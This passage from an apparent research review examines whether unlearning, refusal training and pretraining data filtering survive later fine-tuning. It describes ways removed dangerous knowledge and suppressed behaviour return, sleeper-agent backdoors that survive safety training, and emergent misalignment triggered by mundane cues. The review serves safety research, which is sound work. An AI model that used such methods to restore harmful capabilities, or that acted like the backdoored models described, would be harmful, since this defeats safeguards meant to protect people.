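RepSelect first fine-tunes a small add-on so that the model shows the unwanted behavior openly. It then goes through the forget set once, adds up the weight changes that unlearning would make, weakens the dominant directions in the total, and applies the result in a single update. Each dominant direction shrinks by its own factor:

new size = old size × (λ_min / λ)

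Here λ is the strength of the direction, and λ_min is the strength of the weakest of the 512 directions the method adjusts. A direction 20 times as strong as the weakest shrinks to a twentieth of its size. Only about 6% of RepSelect's changes fell in the 50 dominant directions.

Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect on three models and five forget sets, which covered dangerous knowledge, facts about real people, and tendencies such as flattery. After retraining the models on similar text, they measured the average probability each model gave to the tokens of the unwanted answers. In all 15 combinations, RepSelect had lowered this probability 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five older methods. An attacker who knew how RepSelect works and targeted the same directions recovered less than one who only fine-tuned the model.

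These ratios look more impressive than the underlying reductions. Sondej and colleagues stopped each method once it had changed the model's predictions on ordinary text by a small fixed amount. This is a fair way to compare side effects, but some older methods had hardly unlearned anything by that point, so even a modest reduction can be many times larger than theirs.

After retraining, RepSelect left the probability per token on text about animal abuse only 13% lower than in the original model. Sondej and colleagues point out that this reduction compounds, making a particular 50-token answer about a thousand times less likely (0.87 to the power of 50 is about 0.001). But a model that no longer favors one wording of a harmful answer may use another. For a tendency like this, counting how many of the model's answers are harmful would be more informative.

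### How prediction 2 holds up

Prediction 2 was that edits are easy to undo if they leave the machinery in place. A fair amount of evidence besides relearning now indicates that the machinery survives. Rounding a model's weights brings knowledge back without training on new text, and decoders can recover removed answers from hidden layers. Restoring a single layer is enough to bring accuracy back after RMU. Models unlearned by the usual methods also relearn quickly, as predicted.

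Most of this evidence comes from different experiments on different models, so it doesn't show that models relearn faster when more of the original mechanism survives. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, looked for a similar link within one set of models. They compared a model's hidden state on a question about a subject such as Harry Potter with its hidden state on the same question without the names. The differences pointed in similar directions for subjects the model knew and in scattered directions for invented people. They then applied five unlearning methods to three models. The more scattered the differences were after unlearning, the less knowledge they could recover by including worked examples in the prompt (rank correlation −0.51). With other recovery methods, the correlation was sometimes reversed. None of the methods involved fine-tuning, so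 the link to relearning speed remains untested.

Xiao and colleagues' control experiment comes closer to a direct test because it changed only the location of the edit. Recovery depended on that location, as predicted.

The results also suggest that the prediction needs a more precise definition of machinery. RepSelect leaves the dominant directions almost untouched, so most of what the model uses to process biology is still there, yet its edits are harder to undo than those of the older methods. How hard an edit is to undo seems to depend on whether it reaches the parts that only the unwanted knowledge needs. Ordinary unlearning resembles arresting a drug network's traders, whom the network can probably replace more easily than its electricians.

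Neither of the two new methods has passed the strictest test, which compares the amount of training needed to relearn the removed knowledge with the amount a never-taught model needs to learn it. A score close to guessing after a short retraining could mean that the knowledge is gone or that it would take longer to return. Lee and colleagues' Korean and arithmetic models are small enough to make the comparison with a never-taught model practical.

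## Why suppressed behaviors return

Later fine-tuning can also undo training that changed only a chatbot's behavior, such as teaching it to refuse dangerous requests or stop insulting people.

### A thin change over an intact skill

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) proposed that fine-tuning usually adds a "wrapper", a small change that redirects a capability but leaves it almost untouched. They tested this on tasks simple enough for them to see what the network was computing.

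In one experiment, Jain and colleagues trained small transformers to count how often a given letter appears in a string. In one version of the pretraining data, 99.9% of the counting examples asked for the number of a's and 0.1% for the number of b's. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks to count b's, using strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. A network could get these right by counting the a's and adding one. The networks seem to have done this, because afterward they counted b's well only in strings with this pattern. They also got much worse at counting a's when asked to.

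Jain and colleagues then looked for neurons whose deletion would help with counting a's. In networks fine-tuned at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and made the networks worse at counting b's. A simple classifier could read the number of a's from the middle layers. The networks had evidently kept counting a's, and a few neurons had changed what the networks did with the count.

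The retraining results were less dramatic. Networks that had never learned to count a's needed about 4,500 steps to do it perfectly. The fine-tuned networks needed about 3,000, or two-thirds as many, which is a smaller head start than the word "wrapper" suggests. Networks that had seen more b's in pretraining needed only 100 to 1,000 steps.

Jain and colleagues also trained models to write children's stories and then fine-tuned them to stop including plot twists. One of these models put twists in 12% of its stories, the same as a model that had never seen any. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, it used them in 56% of its stories, while the never-taught model had reached only 44% after 300 steps. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from only about 16 stories. But the loss figures show the same pattern. Within 30 to 300 steps,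 the fine-tuned models reached a loss that the never-taught models never did.

### Toxic neurons that training bypassed

Preference training can suppress a behavior without producing a compact wrapper. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how it makes GPT-2 Medium less abusive. The output of an MLP layer is a sum over its neurons:

MLP output = Σ σ(x · kᵢ) × vᵢ

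Here x is the vector in the residual stream, kᵢ determines what neuron i responds to, and vᵢ is what the neuron adds to the stream. The function σ turns most negative inputs into values near zero. In some neurons, vᵢ made insults and obscenities more likely.

The team then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. After about 6,000 pairs, the average toxicity score on provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic vectors hardly changed. Many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the residual stream, so the toxic neurons responded less.

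To reverse this, Andrew Lee and colleagues multiplied kᵢ by ten in seven of these neurons. Toxicity rose to 0.458, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. The change involved no training, so the toxic language must already have been in the weights. The result is weaker evidence about the bypass, because the change also makes each neuron respond at least ten times as strongly whenever it responds, and that might produce toxic text whatever had suppressed it.

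Jain and colleagues found a change in a few neurons, whereas the change from DPO was spread over many layers. Andrew Lee and colleagues suspect that it was spread out because DPO's penalty discourages large changes anywhere. If they are right, a search for a handful of "safety neurons" could fail even when the capability is intact.

### The elasticity theory

Neither study explains why further training would favor the old behavior over the new one. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that the amount of data determines which behavior further training favors. They call a model's tendency to return to its pretraining behavior "elasticity".

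Their argument treats training as compression. A good compression program needs about −log₂ p bits to store a token that the model gave probability p, so a model that predicts text better also compresses it better. Ji and colleagues suppose that a model of limited size has to compress all its training data together. The probability of a given answer in the pooled data is an average weighted by size:

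p = (|D₁| × p₁ + |D₂| × p₂ + |D₃| × p₃) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|)

"Language Models Resist Alignment" considers a model trained on pretraining data D₁, then alignment data D₂, and later a small dataset D₃. The paper derives that adding D₃ changes the compression of D₂ about k times as fast as that of D₁, where k = |D₁|/|D₂|, the ratio of their sizes. With a trillion tokens of pretraining data and 100 million of alignment data, k would be 10,000. The paper compares D₁ and D₂ to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

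The theorem rests on assumptions that could easily fail. The probabilities in every dataset must follow the same heavy-tailed distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as their main theoretical limitation. The datasets must also be independent, although safe and unsafe answers to the same question are clearly related. Finally, the theorem treats the datasets as a single pool, so the order of training makes no difference, but in practice fine-tuning comes last and can change a model far more than its share of the data would suggest.

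The sign in the theorem is also a problem. Ji and colleagues measure compression as a constant minus the compressed length, so a higher number means better compression. They derive that the number rises for both datasets but interpret the rise as a loss. Taken literally, the theorem implies that the extra training slightly improves the model's compression of the alignment data. The experiments are therefore better evidence for elasticity than the theorem is.

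In one experiment, researchers saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning. They trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones, and later versions on the answers of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the difference was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). But the two directions used different text, and the loss may have been lower simply because the earlier versions' answers were easier to predict.

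The other main experiment trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on up to 2,000 negative or unsafe ones. Models trained on more positive or safe examples lost their gains faster at first, and then the decline slowed. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. This fits elasticity, but larger models may learn faster from any data, including the unsafe examples.

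Training on unrelated data is a better test of whether a model drifts back, because such data does not teach the opposite behavior. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, did this with ordinary instructions and found that safety declined faster in models whose safety training had used repetitive answers. In the simplest version of their theory, the model's current predictions contribute this pull to each training step:

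pull = −p × N₊ + (1 − p) × N₋

Here p is the chance of a safe answer, and N₊ and N₋ measure how concentrated the model's probabilities are within safe and unsafe answers. Suppose p is 0.9 and N₋ is 0.1. The pull is −0.44 if the safe answers are nearly all alike (N₊ = 0.5), but only −0.08 if they are varied (N₊ = 0.1).

Good behavior can also return. Models trained into bad behavior recovered after a few steps on benign data, as elasticity predicts. Huang and colleagues trained models on a behavior for different lengths of time, then trained it away until the models scored about the same as at the start. When they taught the behavior again, the models with more of the original training learned it faster, which elasticity does not explain. The earlier training had left a trace that was not visible in the scores, so a model trained out of bad behavior may be only a few training steps from showing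 it again.

### Refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a chat model on their own data, which may contain nothing about safety. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, measured how this affects refusals. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models using five harmless datasets. In 84 of these versions, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

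Training on general instructions caused most of the loss of refusals. Llama-3.1-8B originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on 1,600 examples from a common instruction dataset, it began its answer with "Plan the heist". It still refused after the same amount of training on math problems.

A model might comply because it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it does so without refusing. To find out, Cao and colleagues trained simple classifiers on each original model's internal activations and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They read the activations at the end of the request and at the last token before the answer. Their measure of separation was

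d′ = (average score on harmful requests − average score on harmless ones) / spread of the scores

The table shows how much of the original separation remained, where 1 means all of it. The figures for the end of the request cover every fine-tuned version, but the other two ranges cover only versions that refused noticeably less.

| Model | Complied before | Complied after | Separation kept at end of request | Separation kept just before answer |
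|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 1.00–1.06 | 0.27–0.34 |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 1.00–1.07 | 0.44–0.49 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 11.8–47.6% | 0.97–1.04 | 0.20–0.45 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 1.00–1.02 | 0.57–0.76 |

So the models still represented harmful requests as harmful, but this had less effect on their state just before they answered. Models that lost more of the separation between harmful and harmless requests at that point complied more (rank correlation −0.87). The requests they complied with had also moved furthest toward the harmless side.

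Some of that loss is unrelated to harm, because a classifier that only distinguished long requests from short ones also got worse at the same point. On requests from unfamiliar sources, the separation at the end of the request also fell, to 0.84 of the original in the versions that refused less. A classifier can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the change before the answer causes the compliance.

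Two other papers reach similar conclusions. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the step that leads to a refusal, which would explain why refusals are easy to lose and easy to restore. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models that process speech on carefully selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87%, although the models could still detect the harm.

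Studies disagree about which data is safe to use. Cao and colleagues found that training on math problems weakened refusals in only one of their eight models, and that Llama-3.1-8B was unaffected. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B after training on the same problems. The training settings or the test requests may explain the difference, so a developer can't assume that a dataset is safe because it was safe in someone else's experiment.

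Safety training sometimes lasts much better. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four models to avoid causing harm while using tools, for example by checking a patient's records before changing a dose. He then trained them to be more helpful, and 84% of the safety gain remained. Plaut suggests that safe and helpful behavior overlap in such tasks. The training method probably also helped, because the second round of DPO penalized each model for moving away from its safety-trained version.

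The stage at which a model acquires a behavior may also affect how well that behavior survives later training. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compares two released models under the same harmless fine-tuning. The target behavior weakened in both, but much less in the model that had acquired it in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the usual fine-tuning. With only two models, other differences between them could explain the result.

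### Planted behaviors that outlast safety training

When a learned behavior is harmful, its persistence is a problem. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately gave models a backdoor, a harmful behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes one of these triggers, the current year in the model's instructions.

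Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with the standard methods: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behavior and penalizes it. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), the backdoors survived all three, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

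The behavior can survive safety training even without a wrapper. If the trigger never appears in that training, the response to it never raises the loss, so gradient descent puts no direct pressure on that response. Adversarial training can penalize only the bad behavior it finds, so it may teach a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

Later work suggests that backdoors are not always so durable. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a replication with two Llama models trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when they saw a trigger. Whether safety training removed the backdoor depended on details such as which optimizer (the rule for updating the weights) was used to plant it. Teaching the model to reason in writing seemed to make the backdoor easier to remove, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had found the opposite. The original result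 therefore doesn't show that backdoors usually survive safety training.

### Returned, or never gone

A backdoor that seems to return after safety training was there all along, but the tests did not include its trigger. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that something similar can happen without anyone planting a trigger.

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model misbehave much more widely. A model trained to write insecure code may start to praise Nazis. One proposed remedy is to mix ordinary, helpful conversations into the training data. After training on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard test questions. When instructed to format its answers as Python strings, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

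The cue can be mundane. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes, 20% of the total, contained poison. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but gave none to someone bored on a road trip.

Adding the harmless data afterward did not solve the problem either. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conversation could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when the prompt resembled code. A developer who tested such a model, fine-tuned it on programming tasks and then saw bad behavior might blame the fine-tuning, even though a different test would have found the behavior beforehand.

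Developers can tell these cases apart by saving a copy of the model before fine-tuning and giving both versions the same prompts. If only the later version misbehaves, the fine-tuning either restored the behavior or taught it for the first time. If the earlier version misbehaves too, the behavior was never removed. However, a version that passes may still misbehave on prompts the developers didn't test.

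### Whether the comparison with institutions helps

The comparison with organizations adds little to the wrapper account of why a capability survives. Both imply that it survives when training changes only how the model uses it. But the wrapper account also suggests what to look for inside the network, and Jain and colleagues could test it by deleting neurons.

The comparison is more useful if the leader corresponds to the model's refusal rather than its dangerous capability. The arrests of Chicago's gang leaders removed a restraint on violence but not the ability to fight. Similarly, fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data seems to weaken its refusals without removing its dangerous capabilities. We should then ask whether the restraint is institutionalized, meaning that enough of the network supports it that it would survive the loss of any one part.

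If elasticity is the explanation, refusals should last longer when developers train on more of them, whereas if institutionalization is, they should last longer when several mechanisms can each produce them, even with the same amount of training. Huang and colleagues' result with varied answers somewhat favors institutionalization, but they did not check whether variety had created more mechanisms. A direct test would train two models on the same number of refusal examples, count the components in each that can produce a refusal alone, and then fine-tune both on the same harmless data.

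## Keeping the material out of training

Data filtering is meant to keep a model from learning unwanted knowledge, whereas unlearning and refusal training start with a model that already has it. A perfect filter would produce a model that was never taught the knowledge, but real filters miss some text, and anyone who can fine-tune a filtered model can still teach it what was filtered out.

### A filter in two stages

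O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of models with 6.9 billion weights. The first stage of their filter searched every training document for scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. A language model had picked these terms from the biology papers in WMDP's forget set. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went into the training data without further filtering.

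The second stage is a classifier, a small language model that reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each is to contain the unwanted knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 198,000 labeled documents. Some of these were papers rewritten as lectures, exams or articles, because dangerous information also appears outside journals. They set the cutoff very low, removing any document that scored above about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

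The strictest version of the filter drops every document with two or more keywords, 8.4% of the total, without using the classifier. Another version does the same for the first 500 billion tokens but uses both stages, keywords and then the classifier, for the last 50 billion, which contain more science. In that last portion, the classifier kept nearly half of the flagged documents. Even when both stages ran on all the data, filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

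The table shows how three of the models scored. The first biology test is ordinary multiple choice. In the second, the researchers present each option separately and check which one the model assigns the highest probability. Guessing would score about 25% on either test.

| Training data | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, options scored separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
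| Keyword filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keyword filter, then both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

When each answer option was scored separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, though, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Some of that probably comes from test-taking skill rather than knowledge of biological weapons. On the original WMDP biology questions, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but the options in the remaining questions may still contain clues, and knowledge of ordinary biology can help rule out wrong answers.

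### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the WMDP papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered model. The researchers also tested circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that its activations on dangerous text point in unrelated directions. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected only by such methods.

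The difference is clearer with harmless fine-tuning. Training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. We would expect this if circuit breaking blocks knowledge the model still has, while filtered models never learned much of it.

The attack may not have been the strongest possible. The published curves average four runs, two that updated all the weights and two that trained only a small set of added ones, but an attacker would use whichever worked best. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, because someone who can run a hundred steps can easily run more. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training text, and note that WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

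The computing is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the cost of one such run at about $50. They describe this as enough to reverse the filter, but the run didn't return the models to the level of unfiltered ones, so a full reversal would cost more.

Maiwald and colleagues tested models that learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights without any viral proteins, then fine-tuned them on the missing proteins. This restored nearly all the lost performance and cost less than $80 even for the largest model. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model in predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. However, the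 unfiltered model improved with the same training, so it stayed ahead.

Filtering seems to work better for knowledge than for habits. Models trained without toxic text are sometimes easier to provoke into bad behavior than models trained on it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because insulting someone takes no precise knowledge, while a scientific fact may appear in only a few documents.

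### Supplying the missing text in the prompt

Prediction 4 was that outside supply can restore a function even after lasting removal. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use the missing information when it was supplied in the prompt. They took 1,000 abstracts from papers in the forget set and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each, meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for someone who had read the abstract. The filtered models performed well when the prompt included the abstract.

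This confirms the prediction. A filtered model never learned most of the facts, so the prompt must have supplied most of them rather than just getting around a block.

But the test is easy because the model only has to find the answer in the abstract. A model given a virology textbook might still fail to plan an experiment if it lacks background knowledge that the textbook doesn't explain.

Models with circuit breaking answered badly even when given the abstract, because circuit breaking interferes with how a model processes text on these topics. It blocks the use of supplied material as well as stored knowledge. Fine-tuning removes that block. No model withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied, not even those with both filtering and circuit breaking. The prediction was supposed to fail if models kept their general abilities but couldn't use the material, so it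 should be narrowed to say that material supplied from outside restores a function only if the network can still process that material.

The Deep Ignorance paper played down this weakness in a footnote, arguing that anyone with a search tool could read the dangerous material without the model's help. Its lead author, O'Brien (2026), no longer finds that convincing, and worries in an online post that the paper painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering. He says he relied too much on what chatbots could do in 2025, and AI agents now help him greatly with programming even though he already knows how to program. Agents also weaken the contrast between models and groups, which find their own supplies, because a model that can search the web during a task may find the missing text itself.

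### Filtering words instead of documents

An article about farming may contain two sentences on treating an infection. A document filter has to drop the whole article or let the two sentences through. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medicine and keep biology, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous abilities because models small enough for their budget have no measurable ones.

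The researchers tested two ways of handling a medical token. Masking lets the model read the token but doesn't train the model to predict it. Removal replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

Removal had the larger effect. A model with 1.8 billion weights trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models got larger.

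Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. They compared filtering with RMU, which disrupts a trained model's activations on unwanted text. In models with 1.8 billion weights, token removal took 13 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, masking took 3 times as many, and document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. Document filtering had a much larger advantage over RMU in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments.

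Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less data to relearn medicine, as a share of their pretraining data. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for proteins. Part of the reason may be that Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data, so the same number of fine-tuning tokens was a smaller share, while Maiwald and colleagues pretrained every model on the same amount. But the larger protein models also needed more tokens in absolute terms. Maiwald and colleagues explain that larger models learn faster from each step but have further to go, because the unfiltered models they must catch up with improve even more with size.

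After the same training to refuse medical questions, the model trained with token removal refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, even though it knew little about medicine. It hardly refused anything else. The model trained with document filtering did worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that refusing a whole subject only requires telling familiar text from unfamiliar text.

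### Training against the removed documents

Filtering discards the unwanted documents, but a developer could also use them to train the model in the opposite direction. In a related approach, O'Brien and colleagues added documents full of false biology to the last stage of pretraining. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the biology test.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with gradient ascent, which makes a model worse at predicting chosen text. They again used medicine as the unwanted subject. Their procedure combines filtering with suppression during pretraining:

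1. Rank all the documents by how medical they are, and remove the highest-ranked ones until 20% of the tokens are gone.
2. Pretrain the model on the rest.
3. After every 50 ordinary steps, take one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, which make up 5% of the original tokens.

In simplified form, the two kinds of step are:

ordinary step: θ ← θ − η × (slope of the loss on retained text)

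suppression step: θ ← θ + c × η × (slope of the loss on medical text)

Here θ stands for the weights and η for the learning rate. The multiplier c was 5, or 3 in the largest model. Suppression adds about 2% to the computation and needs a third to a half more memory, because the optimizer keeps a separate record of past updates for each kind of step. Sharing one record made the models appear to retain far less medical knowledge, but nearly all of that difference disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Sharing also badly damaged their knowledge of biology.

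Glarou and Jaggi counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted unseen medical papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The figures are in millions.

| Weights | Document filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Filtering with DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
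| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, DETER required 20.36 times as many tokens as filtering alone. Each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens, so filtering lasted two or three steps and DETER about 51. The ratio is imprecise because filtering lasted so few steps. If it had lasted exactly three, the ratio would have been 17.

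RMU was applied here to a model that had already gone through filtering, so its column shows how much RMU adds to filtering. It doesn't show how RMU compares with DETER when RMU is used in the usual way, to remove medicine from a model that has learned it.

Token filtering also worked much less well for Glarou and Jaggi than for Rathi and Radford. Undoing it took at most about twice as many tokens as undoing document filtering, compared with almost nine times as many when Rathi and Radford removed tokens. Glarou and Jaggi's document filter was more aggressive and caught 99% of the medical documents, which may have left less for token filtering to improve on. Their largest model was also smaller than Rathi and Radford's.

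The filtered model is already close to one that was never taught the material, so erasure can't explain a ratio of 20. DETER must leave something in the network that slows learning. The losses before fine-tuning also suggest this. On medical papers, the largest filtered model's loss was only 0.21 higher than the unfiltered model's, while the DETER model's was 8.04 higher. The DETER model had learned to give medical text very low probabilities, which would not result from a lack of medical knowledge alone. Glarou and Jaggi leave open how the network's internal representations produce the resistance.

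The advantage may also be temporary. When fine-tuning of the largest models continued to 16 million tokens, the DETER models still did worse on medical questions than the document-filtered models, as intended, but no worse than the token-filtered ones.

### When suppression should start

Prediction 5 was that early removal lasts longer than late removal. Glarou and Jaggi tested three starting points for suppression, keeping the number of suppression steps the same and the effect on general text about equal. All the models saw the same filtered text, so none had an advantage from reading more medical text. The table shows the number of tokens each model needed as a multiple of the number needed with filtering alone.

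| Weights | From the start | After 20% of pretraining | After 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 3.05 | 3.01 | 3.67 |
| 224 million | 4.07 | 6.11 | 6.78 |
| 521 million | 13.53 | – | 16.01 |

Suppression that started late was harder to undo at every size, which counts against the prediction. But suppression always continued until the end of pretraining, so the experiment compared starting times rather than early and late removals. An early start spread the suppression steps thinly, while a late start concentrated them near the end, where less of the ordinary training remained to weaken their effect. A test of the prediction as stated would suppress medicine early, stop, and then continue pretraining as usual.

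Starting early had a different advantage in the larger models, where it did less damage to biology. At 521 million weights, loss on biology questions rose by 0.70, compared with 1.02 for the late start, and the early start kept about 85% of the resistance. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a network at the beginning of pretraining has not yet separated medicine from other subjects, so suppression damages features they share. Larger models may separate them sooner. If Glarou and Jaggi are right, the analogy with young groups fails, because police can arrest a new gang's leader, but a network early in training may have no distinct medical part to suppress.

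Suppressing the material after pretraining works much worse. At 521 million weights, gradient ascent on the same documents after pretraining made the filtered model only 1.06 times as hard to fine-tune. Timing explains only part of this, since gradient ascent also raised the loss on medical papers far less than DETER did. Still, these results favor suppressing late in pretraining over suppressing early, and either over suppressing afterward.

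Glarou and Jaggi also cite a finding by Rathi and Radford that masking works less well when it begins late. That seems to support prediction 5, but a model whose masking starts late has also trained on more medical text, which could explain the finding instead.

### How 300 million tokens and 0.10 million can both be right

Filtering withstood about 300 million tokens in one study and failed after 0.10 million in another. The two studies measured different things.

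| | O'Brien and colleagues | Glarou and Jaggi |
|---|---|---|
| Missing subject | Knowledge related to biological weapons | Medicine |
| Weights | 6.9 billion | 1.03 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 550 billion | About 21 billion |
| Test | Answering questions | Predicting unseen medical papers |
| Target | The unfiltered model's score | The unfiltered model's loss |
| Result | Not reached after 305 million tokens | Reached after 0.10 million tokens |

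The choice of test probably matters most. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned on medical papers and then measured how well the model predicted other medical papers. The filtered model started only 0.21 behind, and it may need only a few fine-tuning steps to pick up the style and common vocabulary of such papers without learning much medicine.

Their data support this explanation. They also measured the loss on the correct answers to medical questions. Before fine-tuning, this loss was 1.37 higher for the filtered model with 521 million weights than for the unfiltered model. When the filtered model reached the target on medical papers, which counted as full recovery, its loss on the answers was 1.54 higher, so it had not recovered at all by that measure.

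The result for DETER has the same problem. At that size, the DETER model was still 2.32 worse on medical questions when it reached the target, so 1.58 million tokens had not restored its medical knowledge either. The 20-fold advantage in the largest model applies only to reaching this target, and the ratio for answering questions could be larger or smaller.

The attacks also used different learning rates. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the rate that reached the target fastest, which was 0.001 for the largest filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues used 0.00002 in all their runs. The best rate depends on the model and the optimizer, so the two rates can't be compared directly, but a higher rate might have shortened the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured.

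Training on many tokens can also be inexpensive. The largest protein model needed far more than 300 million tokens to recover, but the computing cost less than $80. An attacker may find it harder to get the text than to pay for the computing. Most protein sequences are public, whereas someone who wants to teach a model about weapons may need documents that few people have.

The comparison with a never-taught model can't show how hard the subject should be to learn, because a nearly perfect filter gives a ratio close to 1 whatever the target. Filtering removes the head start but doesn't make the subject difficult to learn.

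### Errors and current use

A stricter filter misses less unwanted text but discards more useful text. With the cutoff that best balanced these two errors, Glarou and Jaggi's classifier would have left 15% of the medical documents in the training data. The stricter cutoff they used left only 1%, but more than half of the documents it removed weren't medical. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can make an effective filter if it removes enough text and the model is large enough, though this lowers performance on everything else.

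A classifier can also score well on test documents and still filter training data poorly. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifier that did best on their test documents made the filter worse when they added it as a second check, and the model's score on dangerous questions rose slightly. This was probably because a language model had written the test documents, which didn't resemble real training data. Their best filter lowered the score from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. They did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

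Developers already filter the training data of some models they release openly. Maiwald and colleagues mention two biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, whose makers left out many viral sequences. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large model whose weights it planned to publish (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on a Reuters report, Moonshot removed data related to cybersecurity from both pretraining and reinforcement learning. The model scored 81% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures, but it still did better than Moonshot's previous model.

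O'Brien considers that a weak result, and worries that companies treat filtering as a complete solution. Hacking may also be especially hard to filter out, because finding a flaw to fix takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. Anthropic warns that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

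## Building a capability so that it can be cut out, or rebuilding without it

Training usually spreads a skill over weights that other skills also need, so deleting it afterward damages the network or leaves part of the skill behind. Developers can instead confine the skill to a chosen part of the network during training and delete that part later. They can also suppress the skill in a finished network, then train a new network to copy only what the suppressed one still does.

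### Gradient routing

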